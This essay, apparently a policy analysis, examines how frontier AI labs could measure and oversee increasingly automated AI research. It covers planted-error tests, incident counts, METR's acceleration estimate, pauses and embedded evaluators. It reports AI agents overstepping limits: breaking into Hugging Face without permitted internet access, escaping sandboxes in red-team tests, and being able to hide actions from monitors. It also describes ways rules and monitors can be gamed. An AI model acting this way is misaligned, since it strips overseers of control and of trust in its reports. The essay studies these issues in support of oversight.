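If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors (80%) and 120 real ones, there are about 150 real errors, so they have missed about 30. This assumes real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers catch only 60% of the real errors, there are 200 and they have missed 80. Tests with deliberate sabotage also don't show how often a model would attempt sabotage unprompted.

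The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. A list of weaknesses helps with repairs but doesn't show what share of attempts OpenAI would catch.

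To measure AI's part in high-stakes decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a short survey to the sign-off for large training runs, compute allocation and model releases. Staff would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, and how people checked its contribution. They may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and a manager who picks from three plans could truthfully report making the decision even if an agent wrote all three. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, but neither it nor Anthropic appears to publish such survey results. Because the answers would reveal strategy, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals.

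Permission lists set out what agents may do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. They take little work to compile, since a company has to make these decisions anyway, but what agents do can differ from what the list allows. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't supposed to have internet access, so a permission list from early July would have been falsely reassuring. Companies have disclosed individual rules, such as Anthropic's requirement that a person approve each code change, but apparently not full lists.

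The last of the six is a count of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a lawsuit by the state of California cites 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". Neither figure is a rate, because neither accounts for how many tasks the agents did. A count could also rise because monitoring improved. If a company goes from catching 20% of incidents to catching 60%, its count triples even if its agents behave no worse. Planted tests would help by estimating the detection rate. At a rate of 60%, for example, 30 detected incidents suggest about 50 in total.

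Most of these measures would detect a problem only after it had happened. Companies would also collect the data themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations check the figures.

### Data on the speed of the loop

How fast oversight has to grow depends on how fast research is moving. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish to make the speed of research easier to estimate. They ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, staff numbers by role and seniority, and spending on experiment compute and inference compute over time. They also want total research spending, adjusted for price changes, and more direct evidence of what AI contributes, such as its share of technical advances or its results when working alone on real training problems.

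The share of spending that goes to inference would be especially useful. Suppose staff and experiment compute triple in a year while inference compute for research grows tenfold. If inference accounts for a share s of spending, Cunningham and colleagues' method gives

growth in research effort = 3^(1 − s) × 10^s

Research effort grows 3.2 times if s is 5% and 4.9 times if s is 40%. If algorithms still become three times as efficient each year, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is about 16% more research effort per ECI point when s is 5% and 22% when s is 40%. Outsiders can't tell which value of s is closer to the truth.

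Researchers with access to a company's own records can answer some of these questions. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's test scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

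METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. On that estimate, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. This is much better evidence that AI is speeding up research than a count of merged code. But it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and a faster pace over one year doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

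In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 could exist because people exaggerate, because other parts of the research slow overall progress, or because the newest model's contribution hasn't yet shown up in test scores. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

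Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about this level. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) says Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. Anthropic said in August that it hadn't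 reached the threshold, and in a November filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment and was giving her own opinion, thinks it already has. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, so a company that waits for clear proof could act too late.

### Remedies and what they cost

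A company can narrow the gap by slowing the automated research, adding oversight capacity, or making the work need less oversight. Each option has drawbacks, but they affect different people.

| Remedy | How it narrows the gap | Cost in speed | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on how long agents work alone | Slows the loop | More waiting for checks | Research teams |
| Tighter permissions | Slows the loop | Waiting for approval, and some tasks agents can't do | Research teams |
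| Limits on compute | Slows the loop | Fewer or smaller experiments | The developer, and later its users |
| Pauses | Slows the loop | The affected work stops | The developer, and later its users |
| More human reviewers | Adds capacity | Less time for new research | The developer |
| Compute reserved for monitoring | Adds capacity | Fewer chips for experiments or customers | The developer and its customers |
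| Better tests and work that is easier to check | Lowers demand | Time at the start, often recovered later | The team that does the extra work |

How much a cap slows a project depends on what else the project is waiting for. In the earlier 40-hour project, with stretches of about three hours between checks, the work took 16.5 hours. A one-hour cap would require 40 checks and raise that to 30 hours. But if the project also had to wait 200 hours for a training run, the cap would increase the total time by only about 6%.

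A limit on compute would slow experiments more than coding, and experiments have the most effect on the next model. It could also push researchers towards smaller experiments, whose results are less likely to hold at larger scales. Reserving compute for monitoring would slow research relatively little. In the production function used earlier, setting aside 5% of experiment compute reduces research output by at most 5%.

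Adding reviewers slows research more in the short run, because the people best able to judge an experiment are the ones who would otherwise be designing the next one. Better tests, complete logs of failed attempts and smaller changes reduce the number of experts a company needs. But one team does the extra work while later teams get much of the benefit, so managers may have to require these measures. Keeping models' chains of thought readable could be a greater sacrifice if it means giving up a more capable design, and a company that did this alone would bear the whole loss.

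OpenAI has also proposed writing safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Writing one delays a training run only if it takes longer than the other preparations, and it makes people look at the evidence before they commit chips to the run. However, if a safety case relies on monitoring, its strength depends on how well the monitors have been tested.

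### Whether the pauses lasted

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Both companies nevertheless paused some work that summer. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

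OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering the training of its most capable models, but it was also short, at 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, it cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

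OpenAI's eleven-day pause took up about 3% of a year. Even for a company improving its models at 1.9 times the old pace, that is about three weeks of progress at the old rate. In return, OpenAI found and repaired weaknesses that its agents might have exploited, which seems well worth the delay. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart, and pausing to repair known kinds of weakness doesn't show that it would pause for longer to look for silent errors in its research.

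### Whether the companies kept their pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", which he considered the key step towards verifying any agreement about pace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access.

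There is a good case for putting evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company that built it, or try to corrupt its successor, long before anyone outside tested it.

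Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, investigate and publish.

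Anthropic has begun to keep its promise. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is open to question because Anthropic pays for its evaluation work and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

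Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to METR as well, arguing that it has close social ties to Anthropic, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its staffing may improve, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but the money doesn't give it authority. METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop a training run the way a bank supervisor might stop a bank from taking a risk.

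OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether models try to subvert their own controls or their successors' alignment.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.
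- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are serious investigations of the right subjects, and the assessors can see some unreleased models and training processes. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who saw something worrying might hesitate to mention it. OpenAI can also redact confidential information from the findings.

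OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It had fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He has reason to be critical, but others agree with him about the access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge.

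Apollo is allowed to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI withholds something important, readers should at least learn that the assessment was incomplete. But six people working for four months amounts to two years of one person's work, so the team will have to choose carefully what to examine.

### The case against slowing down

Slowing automated AI research delays AI's benefits, including some that protect against AI's own dangers. People who would have gained from a medical or scientific advance also lose out, without having any say in the delay. This is a strong argument against stopping all research for a long time, but a weaker one against pausing only the riskiest training or adding a week of checks before a large run.

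Another objection is that rivals may not slow down. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of a careless one. An 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of that lead, while a six-month pause would put the careless developer ahead. Anthropic's February policy reflects this worry by making a pause depend on having a lead. An agreement among companies would reduce the problem, but only for those that joined and only if they could verify each other's compliance. Embedded evaluators could help with verification, although their current access probably isn't enough to rule out a secret project. The objection hardly applies to better tests or fewer wasted training runs, which can make a company both safer and faster.

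Companies can also satisfy a rule without achieving its purpose. If a rule caps each run at three hours, a team can pass the work from one agent to the next. If a rule requires human approval, a reviewer can approve everything. A company that publishes its count of incidents has a reason to look less hard for them. Chan and colleagues add that good results on safety could encourage people to take more risks. Planted errors are harder to game if outsiders choose them and staff don't know where they are, but outsiders would need enough access to plant them in real research.
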